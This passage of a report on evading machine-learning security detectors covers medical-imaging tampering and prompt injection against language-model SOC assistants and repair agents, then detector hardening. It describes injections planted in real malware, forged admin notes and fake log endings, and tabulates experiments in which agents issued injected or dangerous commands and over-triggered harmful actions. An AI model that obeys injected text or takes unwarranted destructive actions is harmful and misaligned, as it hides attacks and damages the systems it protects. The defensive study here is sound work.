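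A language model assigned these scores by judging how far each answer had moved to a wrong but plausible diagnosis. They are not error rates, and some of the answers may have been wrong without the attack. The attack depends on the image having a background, so it may be less effective on tissue slides, where the sample fills most of the picture.

### Bedside monitors and access to records

An attacker who falsifies vital signs could hide a patient's decline or set off alarms until staff stop trusting them. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) lists three ways to reach the data: intercepting unencrypted readings, taking over a device that relays them, and imitating a wireless sensor. None requires knowledge of the detector. As in a water plant, false readings have to agree with each other, because a nurse or a detector could notice if the heart monitor showed a pulse of 70 and a finger sensor showed 130.

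Detectors that protect hospital networks face much the same attacks as those in other organisations. Hospitals also use models to spot staff who open patient records without a good reason. In a published attack on one such model, a doctor or nurse hides a forbidden lookup among other requests chosen to make it seem normal.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues examined that attack in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) and found its assumptions unrealistic. It assumes the attacker knows everything about the detector, information that a hospital's IT staff would normally keep from doctors and nurses. When the attacker had the complete access log, the attack hid the forbidden lookup 77 per cent of the time and hid all the covering requests. With partial knowledge of the log, it hid the forbidden lookup 70 per cent of the time and hid 25 per cent of the covering requests.

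Even partial knowledge would be hard to get. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need to know about 24,700 of the 82,498 requests in a typical week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. The comparison is rough because one patient's visit can produce several requests. Still, an attacker would probably need help from IT staff, who could bypass the detector entirely.

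### Could the attacker simply change the report?

The same objection applies to altered scans. Mirsky and colleagues note that a hospital's image server commonly stores radiologists' reports as well as scans. An intruder with control of that server could rewrite a report, delete a scan or swap two patients' files without machine learning.

The objection is weaker when the attacker controls only the input. A dermatologist can alter a photograph before sending it to an insurer but cannot edit the insurer's verdict. An outside clinic can alter the images on a disc without an account at the hospital that receives it. Even inside a hospital, a device on the scanner's cable can alter a scan before any report exists. If the alteration succeeds, the radiologist writes a false report in good faith, and it matches the scan. An intruder who changed only the report would leave a genuine scan that contradicts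 it.

An attacker who controls the input may have an easier option than evading the detector, such as sending another patient's photograph or describing a procedure falsely. Evasion becomes worthwhile mainly when someone checks for those tricks, so it is most plausible in insurance and in images from outside the hospital. It is least plausible for an intruder who already controls the hospital's servers.

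Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that a later mismatch would reveal that someone had changed the file. This would stop a dermatologist from editing a photograph afterwards, but not from choosing the camera angle or putting a patch on the lens.

### Deliberate evasion and ordinary failure

A medical model can also fail without an attacker, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats patients unlike those in the training data. If a model's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent on a new scanner that produces 10,000 images a year, it makes 1,000 more errors a year. A fraudster who alters 20 images adds at most 20 errors, but can choose which patients those errors affect.

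Resistance to natural variation and resistance to attack need different tests. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the pixel changes in their attacks have almost no chance of occurring naturally, so good results on a new scanner are little evidence of resistance to attack. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes measuring how often small changes cause errors, instead of whether any small change can cause one. If a classifier misjudges 2 of 1,000 slightly blurred copies of a scan, it is 99.8 per cent robust by this measure. That figure is useful to a hospital worried about blur, but less useful against an attacker, who would look for the two copies that fail.

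Deliberate evasion is well documented in experiments, but none of those described here recorded a real attack on a patient's diagnosis. The four models that Clusmann and colleagues tested missed 17 to 41 per cent of obvious cancers even on unaltered images. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) used images of naturally unusual anatomy to find critical weaknesses in vision-language models. Ordinary failure is therefore the better documented danger to patients, although these studies do not measure how much accuracy falls when a hospital changes its scanners.

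## What changes when the detector is a language model?

A language model that checks files, logs or alerts reads them as text, some of which the attacker may have written. The attacker can add words that the model may take as an instruction, such as a forged administrator's note saying the traffic is harmless. This is called prompt injection, and in the medical experiments above, it was delivered through images and prompts.

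### How evidence turns into an instruction

Suppose someone tries to log in to a hospital's website with a made-up username. The server rejects the attempt and logs it, including the username. Later, a SOC assistant built on a language model summarizes the day's log entries. The model receives the hospital's instructions, followed by the log entries, as one piece of text. If the username is a sentence addressed to the model, only its wording and position distinguish it from the hospital's instructions.

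*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other parts of a log that an outsider can fill in, including web addresses, domain-name lookups and the text that identifies a browser. The paper assumes an attacker who has no password or access to the internal network, and who knows only that a language model will read the logs at some point.

The toy malware detector would count an injected sentence as more harmless text, regardless of its meaning. An attacker needs no gradients, substitute model or long series of queries to write an injection, because they can use ordinary language and guess what might work. The injection also rarely interferes with the attack itself, since a comment in a malicious script never runs and a server logs a strange username the same way it logs a normal one.

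The attacker's text has to reach the model in readable form. Log systems shorten, reformat and discard data, so Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* tested which attacker-written fields remain readable after passing through a real company's systems.

### Injections found in real malware

In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malware sample called Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes text in the sample that told language models to forget their earlier instructions and report finding no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis. The sample looked half-finished, so it may have been an experiment.

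A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate attempt in a spying program for Apple computers that the researchers linked with high confidence to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about full disks, memory shortages and repeated failures. They imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass data to its model. A model that treated them as real might abandon the analysis because its session appeared to be failing. SentinelLABS reported no case in which this worked. Conventional scanners on VirusTotal had not flagged the program, but the fake messages probably did not cause this, because they target language models.

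Other attackers have tried to make the model refuse to continue. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that opens with a long comment containing fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment has no effect when the program runs, but a model trained to avoid such subjects might stop analyzing the file. According to the analysis Schneier quotes, this could work on poorly designed systems that send the start of a file straight to a model, but the analysis gives no example of it working.

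ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a similar trick, in which attackers put a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script comment. Markovic's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reported it at the end of August. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and notes that public reports do not name any model or product that the trick defeated.

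A refusal helps the attacker only if the system treats it as no alarm. BugsToday recommends passing refused files to a person. Attackers could then waste analysts' time by sending many such files, although a simple rule could spot a request about nuclear weapons in a script.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026) surveys these techniques under the name "AI-analysis evasion". The published cases show that attackers are trying injection, but they do not show that it works. However, researchers can describe only the samples they have found, and a successful injection would make a sample harder to find.

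### Experiments on log analysis

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often injection could succeed. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on artificial log entries. Each test used 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and the researchers added an injection to every malicious one. They compared four kinds:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a SOC administrator
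- a fake end to the log, followed by a false verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. False claims of authority led it to label malicious entries harmless 68 per cent of the time, while direct orders never did. The fake ending worked best on summaries, 96 per cent of which left out the attack, played it down or suggested no action was needed. Orders disguised as encoded data never worked, which suggests the model seldom missed these attacks without a persuasive injection.

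The researchers then added defences. The table shows the success rate of the most effective injection for each task, and the average success rate across all four injections and three tasks.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Marking fields and removing suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
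| Marking fields and restricting the output to fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include injections that rarely worked. An attacker who used a fake ending would still corrupt 38 per cent of summaries under the defence with the best average. Restricting the output to a list of answers prevents the model from writing a misleading paragraph, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

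*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attacks. The injections were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average and 88.2 per cent at most. The paper also tested injections split across several entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would receive only fragments. The model could still combine them, and the split injections succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time.

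Other experiments found much lower rates. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports 362 successes in 2,250 runs, or 16.1 per cent, against log summarisers built on five open models. These studies used different models, injections and definitions of success, so no single figure describes the risk.

Even the wording of the analyst's request can matter. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Nakajima tested agents that investigate compromised computers. These agents are language models that can use tools, such as a program that lists a computer's scheduled tasks. Nakajima hid an instruction in the settings of a malicious task and added closing brackets so that the instruction seemed to lie outside the tool's results.

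The experiment covered four models and four ways of requesting the same check, with 50 trials of each combination. When the request set out the steps and required a structured answer with reasons, the injection hid the malicious task in 0 to 12 per cent of trials. With looser requests, the rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The strict request also listed warning signs for the agent to look for, so its format may not explain the whole difference. That could be why Pandey and Bhujang, who restricted only the final answer, found a weaker effect.

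### When the model can act

A SOC assistant that only writes summaries can mislead an analyst, but one that can also change firewall rules or disconnect computers can do damage directly.

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. Shah put 32 injections into logs, error reports and similar records, and ran each one five times on eight models. Some injections were obvious, while others resembled ordinary repair instructions and cited invented company procedures. The test system intercepted every command before it could run. The table shows how often each model issued the injected command word for word, and how often it issued any command Shah classed as dangerous.

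| Model | Injected command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless logs | Injected command when told only to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
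| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the injected command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4 per cent of trials, even though it detected an injection in 72 per cent. It issued no dangerous commands on harmless logs, so the injections probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on altered ones, but more than half of those it issued on altered logs were the injected command. The classification of commands is rough because Shah used text patterns to identify dangerous ones.

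An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it an order. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. The attacker sends faulty requests to a public website, which records the resulting errors along with text from the requests. In that text, the attacker gives a false explanation for the errors and recommends a harmful repair, such as installing an old program version with a known security hole. The flood of errors also triggers the alert that starts the agent's investigation.

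The researchers tried this on three applications with two types of agent, two models and three harmful repairs, running each combination five times. The agents recommended the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the 180 trials. In a separate test on one of the easiest combinations, the researchers used ordinary injections, which ordered the agent to make the change. These all failed, and the agent often identified them as malicious. The indirect attack worked less well on an application that recorded only web addresses, partly because encoding special characters garbled the text.

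Like the false sensor readings in the power grid, this attack supplies evidence that leads the agent to a wrong conclusion. Teaching a model to ignore instructions in its data may therefore not stop the attack. A human reviewer could miss the problem too, because agents often made the false explanation more convincing by adding genuine details about the system.

Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for attacks in which text in a log causes an automated SOC to take a harmful action. In a test on a real detection-and-response system, three of eight attack scenarios succeeded, and one made the SOC block its own network gateway. At a hospital or utility, blocking the gateway could cut off many machines at once, even if the attacker had no access to the firewall. The test covered only one model and one installation.

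### Over-triggering

Agents can also cause this kind of damage by acting too readily, which researchers call over-triggering. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. Every incident contained a genuine attack that began with a phishing email and moved through the network towards stealing data. The agent had 15 steps to search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Some of the evidence contained prompt injections. The last column of the table is calculated from the first two.

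| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually also acted against something harmless. Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with partial restraint because it investigated longer and made mistakes in fewer incidents. However, most of its advantage came from acting less often. When it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. The scoring did not penalise an agent for letting the attack continue.

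Realistic injections influenced the models' actions in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, and obvious ones in no more than 7 per cent. Over-triggering was much more common, so injections probably did not cause most of it. Running the same incidents without injections would have settled the question, but Barnes did not do this.

Attackers can also make the software that checks an agent's actions overly cautious. In one example from *From Shield to Target* (2026), text in a shared project file made the checker reason at length about every step of a programming task. Checking time rose from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes, and the checker began to rate legitimate actions as high-risk.

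Some defences write new rules for themselves after an attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that one successful injection can lead such a defence to adopt an overly broad rule. For example, after an injection adds an outsider to a private channel, the defence may start refusing legitimate invitations. This is closer to poisoning than to evasion, because the attacker changes the defence's later behaviour.

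### Marking, filtering and masking untrusted text

Marking log fields as untrusted takes little effort. In the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, it greatly reduced the number of false labels but helped much less with summaries and recommendations. Filters meant to detect injections can miss them inside logs. In Shah's experiment, Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 injections and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log. Timestamps, error codes and service names made the injections look like normal records. Amazon's filter did not inspect the data that the agent's tools returned.

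Combining defences works better. Karanjai and colleagues filtered the input, strengthened the model's instructions and checked its output, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4 per cent. About 8.4 per cent of attacks still succeeded, which may be too many for a system that outsiders can send text to all day.

Pasquini and colleagues went further and removed the untrusted text. Their software substitutes a neutral label for anything a user could have supplied, so an injected username might become "User 12". The same username always gets the same label, which lets the agent connect related entries. To find the fields that need masking, the researchers sent a marker through every part of the application they could reach and looked for it in the records. With masking in place, none of their attacks succeeded. An attacker could still get through a field this search had missed.

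Masking suits fault diagnosis because an agent can usually explain a failure without reading what users typed, but a security detector often needs that text. Evidence of a database attack may be in the web address, for example, so replacing the address with a label would hide the attack along with the prompt injection. As a compromise, conventional software could inspect the original address and pass the model a fixed description, such as "database attack suspected". The model would then depend on how well that software recognises attacks.

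### Separating reading from acting

Another approach lets the model read everything but limits what it can do. In Shah's experiment, telling agents to investigate without making repairs stopped almost all the injected commands, except on Llama. Removing the agent's ability to issue such commands would be safer than relying on it to follow that instruction.

In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026), the model proposes actions and a separate program decides whether to carry them out. The program applies fixed rules and can allow an action, block it or ask a person. One rule blocks any attempt to isolate or shut down the most critical machines, whatever reason the model gives, and it still applies even if injected text changes the model's proposal.

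Addington tested this on 50 artificial incidents, with five runs each. The share of unsafe actions fell from 22 per cent to zero in the adversarial cases and from 14 per cent to zero for unusual but harmless events. But the program also blocked 6 per cent of valid responses to real threats. When the only rule was that proposals follow a set format, the share of unsafe actions in the adversarial cases fell only to 18 per cent. The protection depends on an accurate list of critical machines, so Addington treats any unlisted machine as critical.

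Nguyen's defence checks where the details of an action come from. The SOC can block an address only if it comes from a trusted field, not from the model's reasoning about the log. This reduced successful attacks from three of eight to none. Eight scenarios are too few to show that the defence is reliable, since one that failed 20 per cent of the time would still have a 17 per cent chance of passing eight independent tests.

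Strict checks can also stop a legitimate response. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes agents that can act only through reports in a fixed format. In 18 trials of a simulated attack, 13 reports led to a block that contained the attack, four failed the format check and one recommended no action.

Limiting the model's actions does little to prevent evasion. If an injection convinces the model that a malicious file is harmless, the model proposes no action and the rules have nothing to block. Nakajima found that reducing an agent's permissions stopped it from running the attacker's commands but not from hiding evidence or blaming harmless programs.

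### Keeping conventional checks

Conventional detectors can cover part of this gap because they do not follow instructions. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, rules that search for known patterns or suspicious behaviour still work on the spyware that contains the weapons text. An attacker would have to evade those rules by other means, such as the file changes that fool static malware detectors.

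If a language model reviews alarms from a conventional detector and can cancel them, one injection may be enough to hide an attack that the detector caught. If the model can only add alarms, injection cannot hide those attacks, but the model also cannot reduce false alarms, which is one of the main reasons for using it in a SOC. An organisation could let the model dismiss minor alarms but allow only a person to dismiss serious ones. That person should see the original log entries, because an attacker may have manipulated the model's summary to leave out the evidence.

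### Do the results apply to newer models?

The newest models named in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Shah tested in April 2026. None of the named models is a leading model from late 2026, so the experiments' success rates may not apply to the best models now in use.

There are signs that models are getting better at resisting these attacks. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, built from earlier research, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time against an undefended model labelling log entries, but they never worked on GPT-4o-mini. In the experiment with false repair advice, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 84 per cent against the newer GPT-4.1. The two Claude models also did much better than most others in Shah's test.

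But newer or larger models are not always safer. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed more injections than Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same family, and GPT-5.2 took wrong actions in more incidents than any other model Barnes tested. Even Sonnet's perfect score over 160 trials is statistically consistent with attacks succeeding up to 2.3 per cent of the time, which could be enough for an attacker who can try many times. Most of these experiments used injections that the researchers had written in advance, while a determined attacker could keep revising them.

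Results on older and smaller models also remain relevant because some organizations may be unable to use the best ones. Nakajima demonstrated the attacks on an open model, Qwen3-235B, because investigators may not want to send sensitive data to an outside provider and may need to work on isolated networks. Hospitals and industrial plants often face the same restrictions, so some may run models that are easier to fool.

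## How are detectors hardened, and how well does it work?

Engineers harden a detector by training it on disguised attacks, restricting what can lower its score, averaging its answers over many noisy copies of an input, or keeping part of it secret. Each method works against only some kinds of evasion. Models whose scores cannot fall when an attacker adds material offer the strongest guarantee, but they are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

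### Why hardening can cost accuracy

The toy malware detector computes 3*a* + 2*b* − *c* and raises an alarm at 5 or more, so an attacker can evade it by adding harmless features such as help text, which raise *c*. Without the −*c* term, the malware with three added features (*a* = 2, *b* = 1, *c* = 4) scores 8 instead of 4, and the detector catches it no matter how much help text the attacker adds.

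But the change also causes false alarms. Suppose a harmless backup tool has *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3. It used to score 2, but without the −*c* term it scores 5 and sets off the alarm. The detector can no longer use the tool's help text as weak evidence that the tool is harmless.

Researchers describe this tradeoff using clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a specified attack. Dropping −*c* raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy.

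Raising the threshold to 6 would stop the false alarm on the backup tool, but the detector would then miss malware that the original detector caught, with *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 and a score of 5. This malware differs from the backup tool only in *c*. If an attacker adds three pieces of help text, the two programs have the same values for all three features, and no detector that reads only those features can tell them apart.

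### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that solve:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training input, *y* is its correct label, and *f* is the model. Δ is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the most damaging permitted change. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to limit the damage. In practice, the training software attacks each example in a batch, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, and repeats this many times. Developers often include the unaltered examples to protect clean accuracy.

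Suppose the toy detector's developer sets Δ to allow adding up to three harmless features. The worst permitted change lowers the original malware's score from 7 to 4. Training might halve the weight on *c*, which gives 3*a* + 2*b* − 0.5*c*. The disguised malware now scores 6 and the backup tool scores 3.5, so the detector classifies both correctly. But an attacker who adds six harmless features lowers the malware's score to 4.5 and evades detection.

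In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a model that helps Gmail identify attachment types. They trained versions of the model on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Training with larger limits made the model more robust, but nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker altered more bytes than the training limit. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99 per cent to 97 per cent with a limit of 10 bytes, and to below 90 per cent with a limit of 15.

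Adversarial training has reduced accuracy on clean traffic much less in other experiments. In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) tested five network detectors that keep learning as traffic arrives. An evasion attack cut the accuracy of one of them, Leveraging Bagging, from 99.6 to 83.4 per cent. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 99.3 per cent on clean traffic and 98.5 per cent under attack.

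However, the simulated attacker was weak. It changed one feature at a time and kept a change only if it alone made the detector give a wrong answer, so it could never find an evasion that required two changes together. Giving the attacker a larger budget therefore made no difference, and Nwokoye and colleagues warn that this does not prove resilience. They also measured robustness on records the models had already learned from. On new records, the adversarially trained version of Leveraging Bagging was less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one.

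### Models that additions cannot fool

A monotonic model never lowers its score when a feature increases. Removing the −*c* term makes the toy detector monotonic, because both remaining weights are positive.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a malware detector is robust if the attacker's changes never lower any feature and the model is monotonic. Every altered version then scores at least as high as the original malware, so if the detector catches the original, it also catches the altered versions. Unlike adversarial training, this method protects against such changes of any size.

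*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from the security company Kaspersky Lab, describes a detector that reads a running program's log. Each new line can raise the program's suspicion score but never lower it. This property, called monotonicity, lowered one malware classifier's detection rate by 13 per cent, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019).

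Gimenez and colleagues compared ordinary and monotonic models on Windows malware. They used one set of 40 features, chosen because an attacker would find them hard to reduce, and EMBER, a standard set of several thousand. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught, giving each attack 60 seconds. In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Robustness is the share of samples that no attack disguised.

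| Model | Features | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Hand-picked | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | Hand-picked | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | Hand-picked | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, adversarially trained | EMBER | 97.6% | About 95% |
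| Random forest, fragile features removed | Part of EMBER | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotonic network was less robust than the ordinary one on EMBER because some EMBER features break the first condition. One set of features gives the proportion of a file's bytes that have each value. If 30 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values cuts the proportion from 30 to 15 per cent. The attacker has lowered a feature by adding material, so the proof no longer applies.

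Choosing better features helped more than making the model monotonic. For the last row, the researchers removed every feature whose values had been lowered by a collection of 1,033 known attacks. The random forest then resisted every attack and lost only one percentage point of AUC, even though it was not monotonic. But unlike a monotonic model with suitable features, it has no guarantee against new attacks.

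In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested monotonic models on a larger scale, using 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated the detectors every month and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The strongest attacker knew everything about the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. This attacker disguised at least 95 per cent of the malware that most ordinary detectors had caught, but never evaded a monotonic detector.

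The table shows how much monotonicity lowered F1 scores when there was no attack. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are genuine.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
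| MalSets, a new design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

An ordinary neural network adds up the contributions of an app's features, so harmless features can cancel out malicious ones. MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues designed, instead describes each feature with 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value across all features in each position. If a malicious feature has a value of 0.9 in some position, adding a hundred harmless features with a value of 0.1 there leaves the maximum at 0.9. The final score is a weighted sum of these maxima with no negative weights, so adding features can't lower it.

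The monotonic version of MalSets did better than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, even without an attack. But an F1 of 38.4 is still low, and the guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker who removes or rewrites the malicious features may still evade detection.

### When is the trade avoidable?

The trade-off is unavoidable when an attacker can fake the only evidence that a program is harmless, but it shrinks when the detector has other evidence.

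If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one plus some others, a monotonic detector must score the harmless app at least as high as the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues found that this overlap affected 32 per cent of malware when the detectors read 10,000 selected features, 14 per cent when they read 100,000, and 3 per cent when they read every feature. MalSets can read features that did not exist when its developers trained it, because it converts each feature's text into numbers. Reading every feature instead of the selected 10,000 raised the monotonic version's F1 from 35.0 to 38.4.

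A detector can also keep using an easily faked feature if its influence is limited. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) proposes limiting how far such features can lower a score, so that an attacker who changes only those features cannot hide an input the detector was very confident about. In the toy detector, *c* might be allowed to lower the score by at most 2. The table compares this version with the others.

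| Program (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Original | Half weight on *c* | Effect of *c* limited to 2 | No *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, three features added (2, 1, 4) | 4, miss | 6, alarm | 6, alarm | 8, alarm |
| Malware, six features added (2, 1, 7) | 1, miss | 4.5, miss | 6, alarm | 8, alarm |
| Milder malware, four features added (2, 0, 4) | 2, miss | 4, miss | 4, miss | 6, alarm |
| Backup tool (1, 1, 3) | 2, no alarm | 3.5, no alarm | 3, no alarm | 5, false alarm |
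| Harmless utility (1, 1, 1) | 4, no alarm | 4.5, no alarm | 4, no alarm | 5, false alarm |
| Remote-management tool (2, 0, 1) | 5, false alarm | 5.5, false alarm | 5, false alarm | 6, false alarm |

With the limit, the detector makes two mistakes on these six programs, fewer than any other version. It always catches malware for which 3*a* + 2*b* is at least 7, but an attacker can still hide milder malware.

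The better choice also depends on how often attackers disguise their malware. In a test by Herzog and colleagues, the attacker disguised every malicious app, and the detectors learned from 400 apps that analysts labelled each month. The ordinary version of MalSets learned to recognise many of the disguises, and the attack's success rate fell from 96.5 to 24.5 per cent. But its F1 was still only 30 to 37, depending on the attacker's strategy, compared with 38.4 for the monotonic version. When no apps were disguised, the ordinary version scored almost ten points higher than the monotonic one.

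### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing produces a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, that no change below a certain size can alter the detector's answer. The detector judges many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. An attacker's small change has little effect on how often each answer occurs because the noise is much larger.

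Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied this method to language models that read descriptions of network traffic. For each traffic record, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make 20 noisy copies and note the model's most common answer.
2. Make 200 more noisy copies and count how many get the same answer.
3. From that count, calculate *p*, a cautious estimate of the chance that a noisy copy gets this answer. The true chance is at least *p* with 99.9 per cent confidence.
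4. If *p* is above one half, return the answer with its certified radius *R*. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The radius is:

*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If *σ* is 0.25 and all 200 copies get the same answer, then *p* is about 0.966, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.83, and *R* is about 0.46.

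Suppose an attacker directly controls 14 features in a dataset. If the attacker moves each one by 5 per cent of its range, the total distance is 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, which is within this radius. Moving each by 15 per cent gives about 0.56, which is outside it, so at this noise level even a unanimous vote of 200 copies cannot guarantee the answer against the larger change.

Li certified that the model's answer would stay correct under the 5 per cent change for 55 to 100 per cent of records in two datasets, depending on the model and noise level. The models first needed training on noisy data, because those without it often gave inconsistent answers. On a third dataset, Li could certify at most 24 per cent of records with the standard training. Training on more noisy copies raised this to 69 per cent for one model and 76 per cent for another.

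Certifying each record takes 220 runs of a language model, which is a lot for a busy network. The certificate holds only if features outside the attacker's direct control stay the same, so it does not cover side effects such as changes in the averages for the whole connection.

Gimenez and colleagues object that guarantees against small changes are unrealistic for malware, since attackers can make large ones. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to this problem by removing whole groups of features as well as adding noise. The method divides the 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. In each of 50 copies, it sets a random 20 per cent of the groups to zero and adds noise to some of the remaining features, then takes a majority vote across the copies. If an attacker's changes affect only a few groups, some copies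 will not contain those changes. The certificate still applies only within a certain radius in feature space, and a tool that rewrites much of a program could change many groups at once.

### Ensembles and input filters

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models so that the others may catch a disguised attack that one misses. This helps little if the models share a weakness. For example, three versions of the toy detector with slightly different weights would all miss malware containing enough help text. A shared weakness may explain why combining ordinary models barely helped in Alatawi's tests on network traffic.

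Models that read different features are less likely to share a weakness. In the tests by Nwokoye and colleagues, the attack lowered the accuracy of Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble, by 16.2 percentage points without adversarial training. It lowered the accuracy of Streaming Random Patches, an ensemble whose members each read a random selection of features, by 8 points. The attack changed single features, so many members of Streaming Random Patches probably never read the altered one.

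Input filters try to remove the disguise from an input, or reject the disguised input, before it reaches the detector. One technique rounds off values. Rounding packet sizes to the nearest 50 bytes would turn 603 back into 600, but it would not undo padding from 500 to 600 bytes. Another technique uses a separate model to reject inputs that look altered. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviews such defences for network detectors and notes that rounding gave inconsistent results across datasets and that rejection can misjudge harmless traffic.

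### The attack on Gmail's file-type model

Gmail has the best-documented hardened detector in everyday use. Running every specialised malware scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first checks a file for known malware, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google has also released as open source.

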